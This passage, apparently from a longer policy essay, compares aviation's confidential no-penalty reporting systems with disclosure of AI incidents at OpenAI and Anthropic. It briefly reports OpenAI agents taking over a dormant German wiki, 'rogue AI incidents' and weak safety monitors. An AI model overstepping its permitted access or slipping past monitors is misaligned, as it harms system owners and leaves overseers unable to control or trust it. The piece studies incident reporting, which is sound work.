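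Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any security incident. Such a delay sets a company back as much as a pause after a failure, but it doesn't give rivals or regulators a failure to cite.

### Punishing the people who report

If every admission leads to a shutdown, a lawsuit or a dismissal, people will admit less. OpenAI's experience supports this concern. Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT, relying partly on risks that OpenAI itself had conceded, according to the filing quoted by thezvi. But secrecy was already common before that filing. OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after others made them public, and its officials chose not to disclose that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose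 AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

Aviation has dealt with this conflict for decades. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly escaped, but their warning never reached TWA's pilots. In 1976 the United States set up a confidential system in which pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

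In 2001 Denmark let air traffic controllers report their mistakes confidentially and without penalty, except in cases such as gross negligence. Naviair, the country's air traffic control company, received 980 reports in the first year, compared with about 15 the year before. The increase was too large to be explained by more mistakes alone, so most had presumably gone unreported before. The figures don't show how many accidents the reports prevented. Voluntary reports also can't show how often mistakes happen, so they would give a company many leads to investigate but no reliable attempt rate for the benefit test.

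The comparison with AI is limited because a pilot shares the danger with the passengers and gains little by hiding it, whereas a developer may keep a contract by staying silent. The owner of a hacked system also needs to know quickly which system was hacked and whose agent was involved, which an anonymous report might leave out. Confidentiality therefore suits reports of near misses and weaknesses in monitors from the people who found them. It shouldn't excuse a developer from notifying those it has harmed, or protect anyone who knowingly files a false report.

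OpenAI has adopted part of this approach. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that any employee may now flag misaligned behaviour for investigation and ask for it to be made public, though technical staff decide whether that happens. OpenAI applied similar reasoning when it trained a model to confess and did not let the confession change the original answer's score.

Inside a company, the hardest part may be that losing a permission feels like a punishment even when nobody intends it as one. A team that loses its coding agent every time it reports a weak monitor has a reason to stop testing the monitor. The company can't let the team keep the agent as a reward for honesty, because the danger is the same whoever found the fault. But it can extend the team's deadlines, send engineers to help with the repair, and discipline only people who hid a failed test.
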